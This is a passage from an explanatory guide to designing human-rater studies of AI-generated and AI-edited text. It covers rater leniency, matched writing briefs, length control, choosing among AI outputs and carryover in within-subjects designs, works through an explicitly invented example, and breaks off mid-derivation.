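# Designing human-rater studies of AI-generated and AI-edited text

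## What a rating of a text is made of

In a human-rater study, people read texts and judge them, usually with a number, so that researchers can compare the ways the texts were produced. Researchers who build text-writing software have run such studies for decades. Psychologists and literary scholars run them too, now that AI tools draft and revise so much ordinary prose. The studies usually compare texts written by people, texts written by people and then edited by AI, and texts generated by AI.

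Rating is only one way to evaluate a text. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, distinguish intrinsic evaluation, which looks at the text by itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures how the text affects people performing a task. Asking a doctor to rate a patient summary is intrinsic, while testing whether the doctor picks the right treatment after reading it is extrinsic. Reiter, in the lecture *Human Evaluation*, calls rating and ranking studies the easiest to do and perhaps the least meaningful. Gehrmann and colleagues complain that human evaluations have high variance and rarely replicate because they are poorly documented. Researchers can identify the sources of much of that variance in advance and plan for them.

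### Raters and what they know

Crowdworkers, recruited through sites such as Prolific, are the easiest raters to get, and friends and students are the cheapest. Reiter advises hiring particular people to judge specialised texts, and used readers in the offshore oil industry for marine weather forecasts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) had five admissions officers judge essays from a pool of 50 human and 50 AI ones. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) used college-educated general readers and holders of a master of fine arts degree, who were paid $75 to judge the quality of ten excerpts. The study also checked the raters' written reasons with an AI detector and excluded anyone who had generated them.

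A rating is blind when the rater does not know which version of the text they are reading. Blind studies differ in how much else the rater knows. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, showed their blind group passages marked only "A" and "B" and did not mention AI in the task. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, told raters that any story might come from a human or an AI, but never which. Both procedures are blind, but raters can still suspect that a text is AI-generated. Mentioning AI invites them to guess, and some guess well. Most of the admissions officers could tell the AI essays from the human ones, though imperfectly.

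Researchers can ask raters to score one text at a time or to choose between two. Reiter did both with the weather forecasts, in separate experiments. Choosing removes the effect of a reader's generosity, because even a generous reader has to prefer one of the two texts. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares the two formats for expert aesthetic judgments. When annotators scored texts singly, their personal averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. Their rankings also agreed somewhat less with the group's, with correlations of 0.714 to 0.870, compared with 0.777 to 0.923 when they chose between two texts. But a simple choice doesn't show how strongly the reader preferred one text, and it places a text only relative to its partner.

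### The running example

The example throughout is an invented study with invented figures. A researcher has 60 items, each a writing brief such as "explain to a new tenant how to read the electricity meter". Each item has three versions: a text a person wrote from the brief, an AI-edited version of that text, and a text an AI generated from the brief alone. That makes 180 texts. Each of 300 raters reads six texts, two of each version and all from different items, and scores them blind for clarity from 0 to 100. The study yields 1,800 ratings, 600 for each version and ten for each text.

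The study by Li and colleagues has nearly this design. It used 427 stories from writing chains, in which a series of people or AI agents planned, wrote and revised one story. Each of 227 Prolific raters read eight stories from eight different chains, and each story received four ratings. On a seven-point scale for creativity, stories from all-AI chains averaged 5.10 and stories from all-human chains averaged 4.35. The gap of 0.75 is a difference between average ratings, and each rating depends on a good deal besides the version.

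### The parts of a rating

Write the score that rater *r* gives to version *v* of item *j* as a sum:

$$Y_{rjv} = \mu + \beta_v + L_r + I_j + T_{jv} + S_{rv} + e_{rjv}$$

The overall mean, μ, is the baseline score. Setting it to the average for human-written texts makes the version's effect, β, zero for them and +4 for AI-edited texts. This +4 is the true effect of AI editing in the example, meaning that AI-edited texts would average four points higher if every possible rater read every possible text. A real researcher doesn't know the true effect and runs the study to estimate it.

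*L* is the rater's leniency, meaning how high they tend to rate texts in general. Leniency can differ a lot between raters. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators who all rated the same generated texts had average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31.

*I* is the item's level. Instructions for boiling an egg are clearer than an account of how the state taxes pensions, whoever writes them. *T* is the text's own deviation, which is whatever makes this one text better or worse beyond the effects of its item and version. For example, the person who wrote about pensions may have happened to open with a helpful comparison, or the AI may have misread that one brief. Every rater who reads the text sees the same comparison or mistake.

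*S* is the rater's taste for a version, over and above general leniency. For example, one reader finds the even tone of AI prose restful and another finds it bland. Such taste mattered a great deal in *Two Emojis of Difference*. The eight systems under test differed clearly relative to leftover noise (F = 18.62), but the differences were far from significant relative to the annotators' disagreement over which systems were good (F = 0.59, p = 0.76).

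The last part, *e*, is noise. The same reader might give the same text 70 before lunch and 62 after. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of AI responses and repeated the choices three days later. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 65% of users changed a rating when they re-rated within a short interval. In the running example, nobody rates a text twice, so the noise also includes any reaction peculiar to one rater and one text, such as a beekeeper's delight at a text about bees, because it can't be separated from the rater's mood at the time.

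Every part except the version's effect varies from rater to rater or text to text, and the example assigns each of these parts a variance. The draws are all independent, including a rater's tastes for different versions and the deviations of different texts from one item.

| Part | Variance | Standard deviation, in points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's leniency | 144 | 12 | 29% |
| Item's level | 64 | 8 | 13% |
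| Text's own deviation | 36 | 6 | 7% |
| Rater's taste for the version | 25 | 5 | 5% |
| Noise | 225 | 15 | 46% |
| Total | 494 | 22.2 | 100% |

A total standard deviation of about 22 points is realistic. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), readability scores averaged 73.0 for AI-written abstracts and 67.9 for human-written ones, with standard deviations of 19.9 and 22.8. The true effect of four points is therefore small, at 0.18 of a standard deviation.

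Treating a rating as a sum is an old idea in measurement. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, do this for psychology experiments in which participants respond to targets such as words or faces. They code two conditions as +1 and −1, so a participant's taste is a single number that raises one condition and lowers the other. To use the example's figures in their formulas for two versions, a reader should therefore enter only half the figure for taste (12.5) and half the figure for text deviation (18), and add the other halves to leniency (making 156.5) and item level (making 82), respectively. The total stays at 494. Educational testing has its own form of the sum. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the log-odds that a rater gives a summary the next higher grade equal the summary's quality minus the rater's severity,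 minus terms for the dimension and the grade. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) splits the variance of essay scores among writers, tasks and raters, and reports that human raters differ more in average stringency than AI raters do.

A simple sum accounts for raters who shift all their scores up or down, but raters also stretch and squeeze the scale. Among the annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. The word "lenient" doesn't describe someone who gives almost nothing but ones and fives. The sum is usually close enough for comparing averages, but near the top of a 0-to-100 scale, a generous rater has no room left to reward a better text.

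### How a raw difference can mislead

Suppose human-written texts average 60 and AI editing adds 4 points. Ana has a leniency of +12 and Ben has −12, each one standard deviation from the mean, so neither is unusual. If Ana reads the human-written version of an average item and Ben reads the AI-edited version, with taste, text deviation and noise all at zero, Ana gives 60 + 12 = 72 and Ben gives 60 + 4 − 12 = 52. AI editing then appears to lower ratings by 20 points, although it raises them by 4. Topic can mislead in the same way even when both raters have average leniency. If one reads a human-written text on eggs (item level +8) and the other reads an AI-edited text on pensions (−8), the ratings are 60 + 8 = 68 and 60 + 4 − 8 = 56, so editing appears to lower ratings by 12 points.

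| Who reads what | Human-written | AI-edited | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana reads human-written, Ben AI-edited | 72 | 52 | −20 |
| Ben reads human-written, Ana AI-edited | 48 | 76 | +28 |
| Human-written on eggs, AI-edited on pensions | 68 | 56 | −12 |
| Human-written on pensions, AI-edited on eggs | 52 | 72 | +20 |

The average of −20 and +28 is +4, and so is the average of −12 and +20. Swapping the raters or the topics gives exactly the true value because this example has no noise.

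Adding raters reliably reduces the effect of differences in leniency only if texts are assigned at random. If a researcher randomly assigns texts to 300 raters, lenient raters are unlikely to be concentrated on one version, and a larger sample shrinks any imbalance that remains. But if the raters of AI-edited texts come from one website and the raters of human-written texts from another, the difference between the two groups stays in the result however large they are. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes a similar problem at a firm whose reviewers scored recordings of an AI that interviews job candidates. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The stricter one joined partway through and did roughly half the work, which by itself would lower the average by about 0.4 standard deviations. The raw scores went flat, but after adjustment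 for reviewers, the AI had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

### Three questions

A researcher may want to know whether the particular 60 AI-edited texts in a study are clearer on average than the 60 human-written ones. The texts' own deviations are then part of the answer, because if the AI happened to do well on these briefs, these texts really are clearer.

More often the researcher wants to claim that *this way of producing text* gives clearer results in general, including on briefs that nobody has written yet. For that claim, the same deviations count as chance error from the choice of texts. In the running example, they would typically move the average gap between the two sets of 60 texts about 1.1 points away from the true +4, even with unlimited raters. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for automatic tests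 of AI models. Its "benchmark accuracy" concerns the questions in the test, while "generalized accuracy" concerns the wider population of similar questions, and two models may differ significantly on one measure and not on the other. How broadly the researcher defines "this way" also matters. The AI stories in the study by Li and colleagues came from GPT-4 Turbo, with fixed instructions and word limits. That model is several generations behind those of late 2026, so the 5.10 is a result about one old system and one procedure.

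Whether *a label saying "AI"* changes the ratings is a separate question, which a study can test by keeping the text the same and changing only the label. Haverals and Martin paired 30 passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, with GPT-4 versions, and asked 556 people which passage in a pair better matched a named style. People chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time when blind, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped. A researcher who had run only the correctly labelled group would have reported no preference, rather than the preference for AI found in the blind group. In the equation, a correct label adds another part that always changes with the version, so no analysis of correctly labelled ratings can separate the label's effect from the version's.

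The general size of the label's effect is less certain. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments in which 27,491 participants consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had a part in it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news item from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty among 254 people who each read one AI-written story. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.72 under a human name, 4.52 under an AI's name and 4.37 with no author line. The two findings conflict only mildly, because 4.52 is about 4% below 4.72 and the study was too small to distinguish a drop of that size from zero. However, a simple penalty for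 AI doesn't easily explain why the unlabelled stories scored lowest.

In a between-subjects design, each rater sees only one version, and the researcher compares groups of raters. Todasco and Cesare did this by giving each person one story under one label. In a within-subjects design, each rater sees several versions, as in the running example, where raters read all three. The researcher then compares ratings from the same person, so Ana's twelve generous points raise both of the ratings being compared.

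## Building matched sets of texts

Comparing ratings from the same person removes the effect of that person's leniency, but not the effect of the texts' topics. To remove that too, the researcher needs a human text and an AI text on the same topic. Matched texts share a source, called the item, and differ only in how a person or an AI turned it into a finished text. The researcher gives the item unchanged to every writer and every model. It can be a writing brief, a question with its background documents, the opening lines of a poem or a finished draft.

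### Three comparisons that look alike

The closest match is between a draft and an AI's edit of that draft. The topic, the facts and most of the writer's good and bad ideas carry over, so a difference in ratings shows what that AI did to drafts of that kind when given that instruction. The difference doesn't show how well the AI writes on its own, and it may not hold for better drafts, which leave less room for improvement.

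A human text and an AI text written from the same brief share only the assignment. The AI may pick different facts or a different order, and those choices are part of what the study measures. The comparison shows which writer does the job better, but not whether content or wording made the difference. Poetry studies often use this design, with the opening of a poem as the brief. Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, gave GPT-2 the first two lines of a human poem to continue. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, cut Czech poems at a natural break, had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza, and paired it with the poet's own.

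Other researchers collect human texts from one place and AI texts from another, so the two sets have no items in common. Their ratings can describe the two collections, which may be enough for someone who wants to know what readers come across, but they can't show that the AI caused the difference. Even if both collections cover the same range of topics, the comparison is less precise because the item levels no longer cancel. In the running example, the typical error from the choice of texts rises from 1.1 points to √(2 × (64 + 36) / 60), or about 1.8 points. If the human texts come from a magazine and the AI texts from homework, collecting more texts won't average out the difference in topics.

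The running example uses both kinds of match because its AI-edited texts share both a brief and a draft with the human texts. An editor is likely to keep whatever the writer did well, so treating the deviations of a draft and its edit as independent is probably too pessimistic. A correlation of 0.5 between the two deviations would reduce the 1.1 points to about 0.8.

### From a population of briefs to finished texts

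The researcher first states which briefs the study covers, for example "everyday questions that a short text can answer", and then draws briefs from that population. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 30 tasks from a collection of 100 legal assignments and balanced them by complexity, practice area and type of task. Exclusion rules are fine if the researcher sets them in advance and reports them, because they define the population. Dropping a brief after seeing that the AI handled it badly changes the population in the AI's favour.

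Researchers should also define "human-written". In the first study by Köbis and Mossink, people recruited online wrote the poems, in a task that took about 11 minutes. The second study used published poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse. Judges preferred the human poem to an AI poem picked by the researchers in 57% of pairs in the first study and 62% in the second. The second study also used a larger version of GPT-2, so the difference in quality between the two sets of human poems is probably greater than those figures suggest. Researchers should therefore report who wrote the texts, what they earned and how long they had.

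A study should also explain how the researchers know that people wrote the human texts. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, paid 34 freelancers to write 903 answers from supplied passages, and told them not to use AI. The web editor saved each text every 300 milliseconds. The researchers replayed the writing at high speed, looking for pasted text, sudden jumps in length and typing without any corrections, and had 86 answers redone after these and other checks. Texts published before AI chatbots were available don't need these checks, but raters may recognise them. In the second poetry study, judges who could name the poets were better at telling which poem a person had written.

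The AI then gets the same full brief as the human writers. Gienapp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the instructions and passages that the freelancers had received. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, writers and models worked from the same prompt, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of the content. If people received that much material and the model received a single line, the comparison would test the difference in briefs as much as the difference in writers.

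The researcher should record the exact model version, every instruction, the date and the settings. A name such as "GPT-4o" covers several releases, so Gienapp and colleagues give the dated one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of words is. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, generated texts from the same 1,000 prompts at three temperatures. A simple classifier told them from human texts 82.2% of the time at the lowest temperature and 79.5% at the highest. The change is small, but readers can't judge it if the report omits the temperature.

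Researchers also need a rule for format, because a chatbot may add headings and bullet points that the human writer did not use, which affects the ratings and reveals which version is the chatbot's. Gienapp and colleagues had people and the model each write a bulleted list, an essay and a news item on every topic. Marklová and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 only for another stanza, and it often rhymed where the modern poets had written free verse. On a five-point scale starting at zero, readers' average score for rhyme in the modern poems was 1.08 for the AI and 0.31 for the poets. Readers may have liked the AI's stanzas partly because they rhymed.

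### When to equalise length

AI texts often differ in length from human ones, in either direction. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), AI essays had a median of 496 words, while people given the same instruction wrote 248. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), AI rewrites were slightly shorter than the originals, averaging 496 words against 511. The rewrites had a higher predicted reading time per word (233.4 milliseconds against 229.9) but a lower total, because they had fewer words. If the lengths had been equal, their total would have been slightly higher.

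Length can matter far more than that. Yang and colleagues had an AI write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked lawyers to choose between pairs. The better document was nearly always longer. The researchers then had the AI rewrite the weaker document so that it was longer than the better one by as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, and their preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helped the better document at first as much as it hurt afterwards, then 70.3 = 50 + Q + L and 43.7 = 50 + Q − L, where L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. Lawyers may favour long documents, or the extra words may contain useful analysis. The experiment can't separate these explanations,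 and rewriting may also have changed the quality in other ways.

Whether to equalise length therefore depends on where the difference comes from and what the researcher wants to claim. The difference is a nuisance when the study created it, for instance by giving people only ten minutes or by setting a word limit for the writers but not the model. It is also a nuisance when real use fixes the length, as with a 200-word box on a form. But if people who use the AI in the ordinary way get shorter texts, and readers find them clearer because they are shorter, brevity is part of the effect. Suppose 1.5 of the 4 points for AI editing in the running example came from cutting needless words. A study that kept the edited texts at their original length would find only 2.5.

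That problem is worst for editing, because a ban on cutting rules out one of the main ways to edit. Shan and colleagues found that requests for concision shortened texts considerably, requests for more detail lengthened them a little, and grammar corrections hardly changed the word count.

When texts should be the same length, it is best to set that length in the brief, with the same target for people and AI. Yang and colleagues accepted the first complete output within 5% of the target and otherwise adjusted the requested word count and tried again. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) also trims both texts to the length of the shorter one. Trimming suits a test of detection software, but it can cut a text off mid-sentence, which a human rater would mark down.

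A researcher who can't decide may add another version of the text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search systems rather than human raters, tests a human text, an AI rewrite that is usually shorter, and a second AI rewrite that is longer. If raters prefer both rewrites to the original, a simple preference for shorter or longer texts can't explain the result.

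### Choosing among outputs

A model usually gives a different text each time it runs, so researchers must choose which one raters see, and that choice can affect whether raters can tell it from human writing. In Köbis and Mossink's second study, GPT-2 wrote several continuations for each professional poem. Some judges saw the continuation that the two researchers agreed was best, and others saw one drawn at random from the same batch. Judges correctly identified the origin in 6.55 of 10 pairs when the AI poem was drawn at random, but in only 5.37 when the researchers had picked it, which was not reliably better than guessing. Other judges, asked which poem they liked more, chose the human one in 6.69 of 10 pairs with random AI poems and 6.23 with picked ones.

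Picking has a large effect in the running example, where a text's own deviation has a standard deviation of 6 points. If a researcher generates five texts for each brief and keeps the best, that text will be about 1.16 standard deviations, or 7 points, above average. This assumes that the deviation is entirely due to chance and that the researcher judges clarity exactly as the raters do. If the researcher's judgment correlates only 0.5 with theirs, the gain is still 3.5 points, nearly as large as the true effect of editing.

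GPT-2 dates from 2019, and later models can do well without a person picking their best output. Marklová and colleagues used GPT-4.5's stanzas without selecting or editing them, because they wanted the sort of text that people put online with little effort. Their 126 readers, who never saw both halves of a pair, identified the author correctly 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They also liked the AI stanzas more, at 2.0 against 1.4. This study differs from the GPT-2 study in language, poets and task as well as model, so comparing the two doesn't show that selection no longer matters, and selected stanzas might have done better still.

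Human texts go through selection too. Before a poem is published, the poet revises it and an editor chooses it, so pairing it with a random AI output compares finished work with a first attempt. The first study by Köbis and Mossink had the opposite imbalance. They drew the human poems at random from those that followed the rules, but picked the AI poems by hand, requiring each to have some poetic feature such as rhyme or rhythm.

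Researchers can limit cherry-picking by writing down the selection rule before generating anything, including how many outputs the model will produce, who chooses among them and by what standard. A rule such as "take the first complete output within the word limit" leaves little room for abuse. Picking the best of five is legitimate if real users do that, but the report then has to describe the picking as part of the version being tested. Yang and colleagues avoided relying on any single output by generating 50 for each task and quality level and drawing from them at random for each lawyer. As a result, two lawyers rarely judged the same document, so the study provides little evidence about agreement on particular texts.

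### Why editing and generation need separate versions

Shan and colleagues tested whether "AI text" is one thing, as many studies treat it. They used about 5,000 human texts from five sources (including Wikipedia and Reddit), about 40,000 texts generated by eight models, and more than 270,000 AI edits of the human texts. They trained a classifier on 14 measures of style, such as variety of vocabulary and sentence length, and also ran EditLens, a neural network that detects AI editing from the words themselves. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a random text of one kind above a random text of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

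| Pair | Style measures | EditLens |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| AI-edited and AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human and AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

On the style measures, edited texts are much closer to human writing than to generated text. They still carry marks of the AI, which EditLens detects. For example, "notably" was 27 times as common in the edits as in the human texts. A study that pools edited and generated texts as "AI" therefore gets an average that depends on how many of each it includes.

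AI edits vary widely in how much they change a text. EditLens classed 1% of grammar corrections as fully AI-generated, but 38% of edits for clarity. About half of all the edits changed between 60% and 80% of the words. Shan and colleagues had asked the models to change 30%, 50% or 70%, but they measured the actual change in each text. Raters' scores for an "AI-edited" version are hard to interpret without both the editing instruction and the measured change.

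### Several models and several prompts

The method of generation can reverse a result, so a study that uses only one method can give a clear but incomplete answer about AI writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, expert readers strongly preferred human writing to that of models given only a prompt (an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference). When the researchers trained a model further (fine-tuning) on an author's complete works, the same readers preferred the AI writing (1.87). *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, by two of the same researchers (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports a similar reversal, from 82.7% of expert choices favoring the human text to 62% favoring the AI text.

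Models also differ from each other. The style classifier separated human texts from those of a small model, Qwen 7B, with 99% accuracy, but from those of GPT-OSS 120B with only 79%. Using several models makes a study's results depend less on the quirks of any one. In the running example, three models could each write on all 60 briefs, producing 180 AI-generated texts instead of 60. Or each could write on 20 briefs assigned at random, which keeps the total at 60 but makes the models harder to compare, since they write on different topics. In both cases the researcher should report each model's result beside the average, because a high score for one model can mask low scores for the other two.

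The same goes for prompts. Applying all 31 editing instructions from Shan and colleagues to 60 drafts would produce 1,860 edits per model, far too many for the example's raters. A rating study can instead choose four or five instructions that people really give and assign them at random to the drafts. Researchers who try out their prompts beforehand should use briefs outside the study, because revising a prompt until the outputs for the 60 study briefs look good is another way of picking the best outputs.

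## One version per rater or several

After preparing the matched texts, the researcher must decide how many versions each rater reads. If Ana and Ben each read several, differences in their leniency don't affect the comparison, but each text may change how they score the next one. The variances in the invented running example show how much this choice can affect precision.

### What cancels in each design

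The standard error of an unbiased estimate is its typical distance from the true value over many repetitions of the study. It is the square root of the sum of the variances from all sources that do not cancel. Averaging *n* independent draws divides their variance by *n*, and subtracting one average from another adds their variances.

Suppose each of the 300 raters reads a single text, so that each version gets 100 raters. Using E for AI-edited and H for human-written, the difference between the two average ratings is

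$$\bar Y_E-\bar Y_H=\beta_E+(\bar L_E-\bar L_H)+(\bar I_E-\bar I_H)+(\bar T_E-\bar T_H)+(\bar S_E-\bar S_H)+(\bar e_E-\bar e_H)$$

The overall mean μ cancels because both averages contain it, and the item term cancels provided that both versions of each brief get the same number of readers. The other terms remain. The two groups are different people, so their average leniency differs by chance, with a variance of 2 × 144/100 = 2.88. Taste adds 2 × 25/100 = 0.50 and noise adds 2 × 225/100 = 4.50. The texts' own deviations add 2 × 36/60 = 1.20, because there are 60 texts of each version however many people read them. (A hundred ratings don't divide evenly among 60 texts, but this barely changes the answer.) The total variance is 9.08, which gives a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with a true effect of 4.

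If each rater instead reads six texts, all of one version, there are six times as many ratings, so the noise term falls to 0.75. The leniency term stays at 2.88, because Ana is as generous on her sixth text as on her first, and each group still has only 100 people. The standard error is 2.3.

In the mixed set, each rater reads two texts of each version, so a rater's leniency, such as Ana's +12, cancels when the versions are compared. This removes the largest remaining term. Differences in taste don't cancel, because Ana may like edited prose more than Ben does, but all 300 raters now contribute to both averages, so that term falls to 2 × 25/300 = 0.17. Ana's six texts come from six briefs, so item levels cancel only over the whole study, where each brief has ten readers per version.

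| Design | Leniency | Taste | Noise | Texts | Sum | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 raters, one text each | 2.88 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 1.20 | 9.08 | 3.0 |
| 300 raters, six texts of one version | 2.88 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 5.33 | 2.3 |
| 300 raters, a mixed six | 0 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| 1,800 raters, one text each | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 2.51 | 1.6 |

The last row has the same 1,800 ratings as the mixed design and nearly the same standard error. The mixed design mainly reduces recruitment. Matching the mixed design exactly with one text per rater would take about 2,580 people, each of whom has to find the study, read the instructions and pass the attention checks before scoring anything. A researcher who can recruit raters cheaply loses little by using separate groups, but one who needs admissions officers or lawyers may have to show each of them several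 versions.

The 1.20 from the choice of texts is the same for every design in the table, and only using more briefs can reduce it. If a claim is only about these 60 texts, this term doesn't count as error, and the four standard errors become 2.8, 2.0, 1.0 and 1.1.

### How earlier texts affect later ratings

Carryover is any effect of an earlier text or question on a later rating. One source is consistency pressure. A rater who has just given a text 70 may rate the next one near 70, either to avoid looking erratic or because the last score is a convenient starting point. This tendency pulls the ratings of different versions together and makes a real difference look smaller.

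Raters who see several versions may also guess the hypothesis. If one text is chatty and contains a typo, and another is smooth and has neat headings, raters can easily work out that the study is about AI. Some will then mark down whatever looks machine-made, and others will deliberately try to be fair to it. Researchers call this a demand effect, and its direction is hard to predict.

Raters also learn as they go, so by the fourth text they know roughly how good the texts get and have settled on what a score of 60 means. They may also have started to notice the same stock phrases, or be bored. A weak text can make the next one seem better. Most of these effects also occur when a rater reads six texts of one version, so using a separate group for each version fully prevents carryover between texts only when each person reads just one.

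### How much does repeated measurement shrink an effect?

Political scientists have tested this on survey questions, with much larger samples than most text-rating studies can recruit. Their standard design shows each respondent one condition and measures the outcome once. In six studies, reported in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared this design with ones that measure the outcome repeatedly. The repeated designs tended to give the same results with much better precision, and Clifford and colleagues encouraged researchers to adopt them.

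Repeated measurement can take two forms, and the difference matters for texts. In a before-and-after design, respondents answer a question, receive a treatment or not, and answer the question again. Each person still sees only one condition, and the first answer is used to adjust for their starting point. In the other form, each person sees both conditions and answers after each. The mixed set in the running example takes this second form, as does a classic wording experiment in which people say whether the government should spend more on "welfare" and, separately, on "assistance to the poor". The wording experiment, with a sample of 900, was the only one of the six original studies to show people both conditions, so there is little support for a general rule.

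Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a far larger test. They gave six experiments to 13,163 American adults in three samples: AmeriSpeak, whose members the survey firm NORC selects at random, and the opt-in sites Prolific and Lucid. Every respondent took part in all six experiments, with a single measurement in two chosen at random and repeated measurement in the other four. For repeated measurement, three of the experiments used the before-and-after form and three showed people both conditions. The effect was smaller under repeated measurement in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The average shrinkage was 20% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%).

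The table gives the results for the three experiments that showed people both conditions, converted to points on a 0-to-100 scale. Each cell lists the effect among people who saw one condition, then the effect among people who saw both.

| Experiment | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on "assistance to the poor" or "welfare" | 20.2, 15.9 | 16.5, 11.0 | 16.9, 13.5 |
| Affirmative action for women or racial minorities | 9.5, 7.9 | 9.4, 5.3 | 9.4, 7.9 |
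| Opioid clinic two miles or a quarter of a mile away | 11.3, 10.1 | 7.1, 12.6 | 4.7, 5.0 |

The average shrinkage across these nine comparisons was 14.9%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.153), compared with 21.0% in the before-and-after experiments (p = 0.003). The clinic result on Prolific accounts for most of the uncertainty, and without it the shrinkage would be 22.7%. I wouldn't drop that result, though, because the effect may be real. A quarter of a mile means little without another distance to compare it with, and seeing both distances may make people care about the difference. Similarly, readers might notice how clear one version of a text is only after reading a muddled one.

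The evidence for consistency pressure is suggestive at best. In the before-and-after experiments, Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their view had changed since the earlier question. The effect shrank by 54% among those who answered correctly and by only 2% among the rest, as expected if people who remember their first answer stick to it. But the treatment made people more likely to answer incorrectly, so the two groups are no longer random samples. Jordan and colleagues warn that this alone could produce the pattern.

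Putting more material between the two measurements didn't help either. The researchers varied the gap from nothing to about twenty questions' worth of other content, expecting people to forget their first answer. Instead, each extra unit was associated with slightly more shrinkage, about 1.4% of the average effect. The filler included other repeated experiments, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, researchers can't count on a few unrelated questions to remove carryover.

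The study was later published in the *American Political Science Review* as *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* (2026). The figures above are from the 2025 draft. An abstract under the later title still reports consistent shrinkage from the same sample, but it recommends repeated measurement for "many" practical applications, whereas the draft recommended it for "most".

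### Is the mixed design still worth it?

If the 20% applies to text ratings, the mixed design would estimate an effect of 3.2 points on average instead of 4, a bias of −0.8. Root mean squared error, here called total error, is the usual measure that combines bias with chance error. It is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error. For the mixed design that is √(0.64 + 2.12), or about 1.7 points. Splitting the same 300 raters into separate groups gives a total error of 2.3 if each rater reads six texts and 3.0 if each reads one, assuming that reading six texts of one version causes no bias of its own. The mixed design's estimate is therefore usually closer to the true effect, despite its bias.

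Showing each rater several versions is also more likely to detect an effect of editing. With an average estimate of 3.2 and a standard error of 1.5, about 59% of studies reach significance. With a separate group of raters for each version, 41% do if each rater reads six texts, and 26% if each reads one.

The advantage depends on the size of the effect, the amount of carryover and the number of raters. The groups reading six texts of one version would have the smaller total error for true effects above about 9 points, because bias grows with the effect and the standard error doesn't. The same would be true if carryover removed more than about 45% of the 4 points, or with more than about 1,500 raters, because extra raters reduce chance error but not bias. In a simulation with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, 20% shrinkage and standard errors cut in half, Jordan and colleagues also found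 that the advantage disappeared with more observations. With about 400 observations, the repeated design missed the true effect by 0.052 on average, compared with 0.079 for the single measurement. With about 1,600, the average errors were about equal, at 0.041 and 0.040.

In the running example, 1,800 raters with one text each would also have a slightly lower total error, 1.6, than the mixed group of 300.

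The 20% figure is borrowed, and there are reasons to expect a different one for texts. Instructions for a meter and an explanation of a pension are less alike than two wordings of one question about poverty, so raters may feel less pull towards a consistent answer. But raters in the example read six texts rather than two, which gives carryover more chances to build up.

### The carryover gap

*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) works out which kind of carryover causes bias, and which doesn't, in studies where each person sees two conditions in random order. The running example is more complicated than that, so here is a simpler invented study with the same variances and the same 60 briefs. Each of 480 raters reads one human-written and one AI-edited text, from different briefs. Half read the human-written text first, and half read the edited text first.

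Nothing has happened yet when a rater scores the first text. Comparing only the first texts therefore gives the true effect on average, written τ (4 points here). The second ratings contain carryover. Call its average *c*<sub>H</sub> for raters who have just read a human-written text and *c*<sub>E</sub> for those who have just read an edited one. The raters who score an edited text second have come from a human-written text, and the reverse is true of the others, so the second texts differ by

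$$(\tau + c_H) - c_E = \tau + \delta, \qquad \delta = c_H - c_E$$

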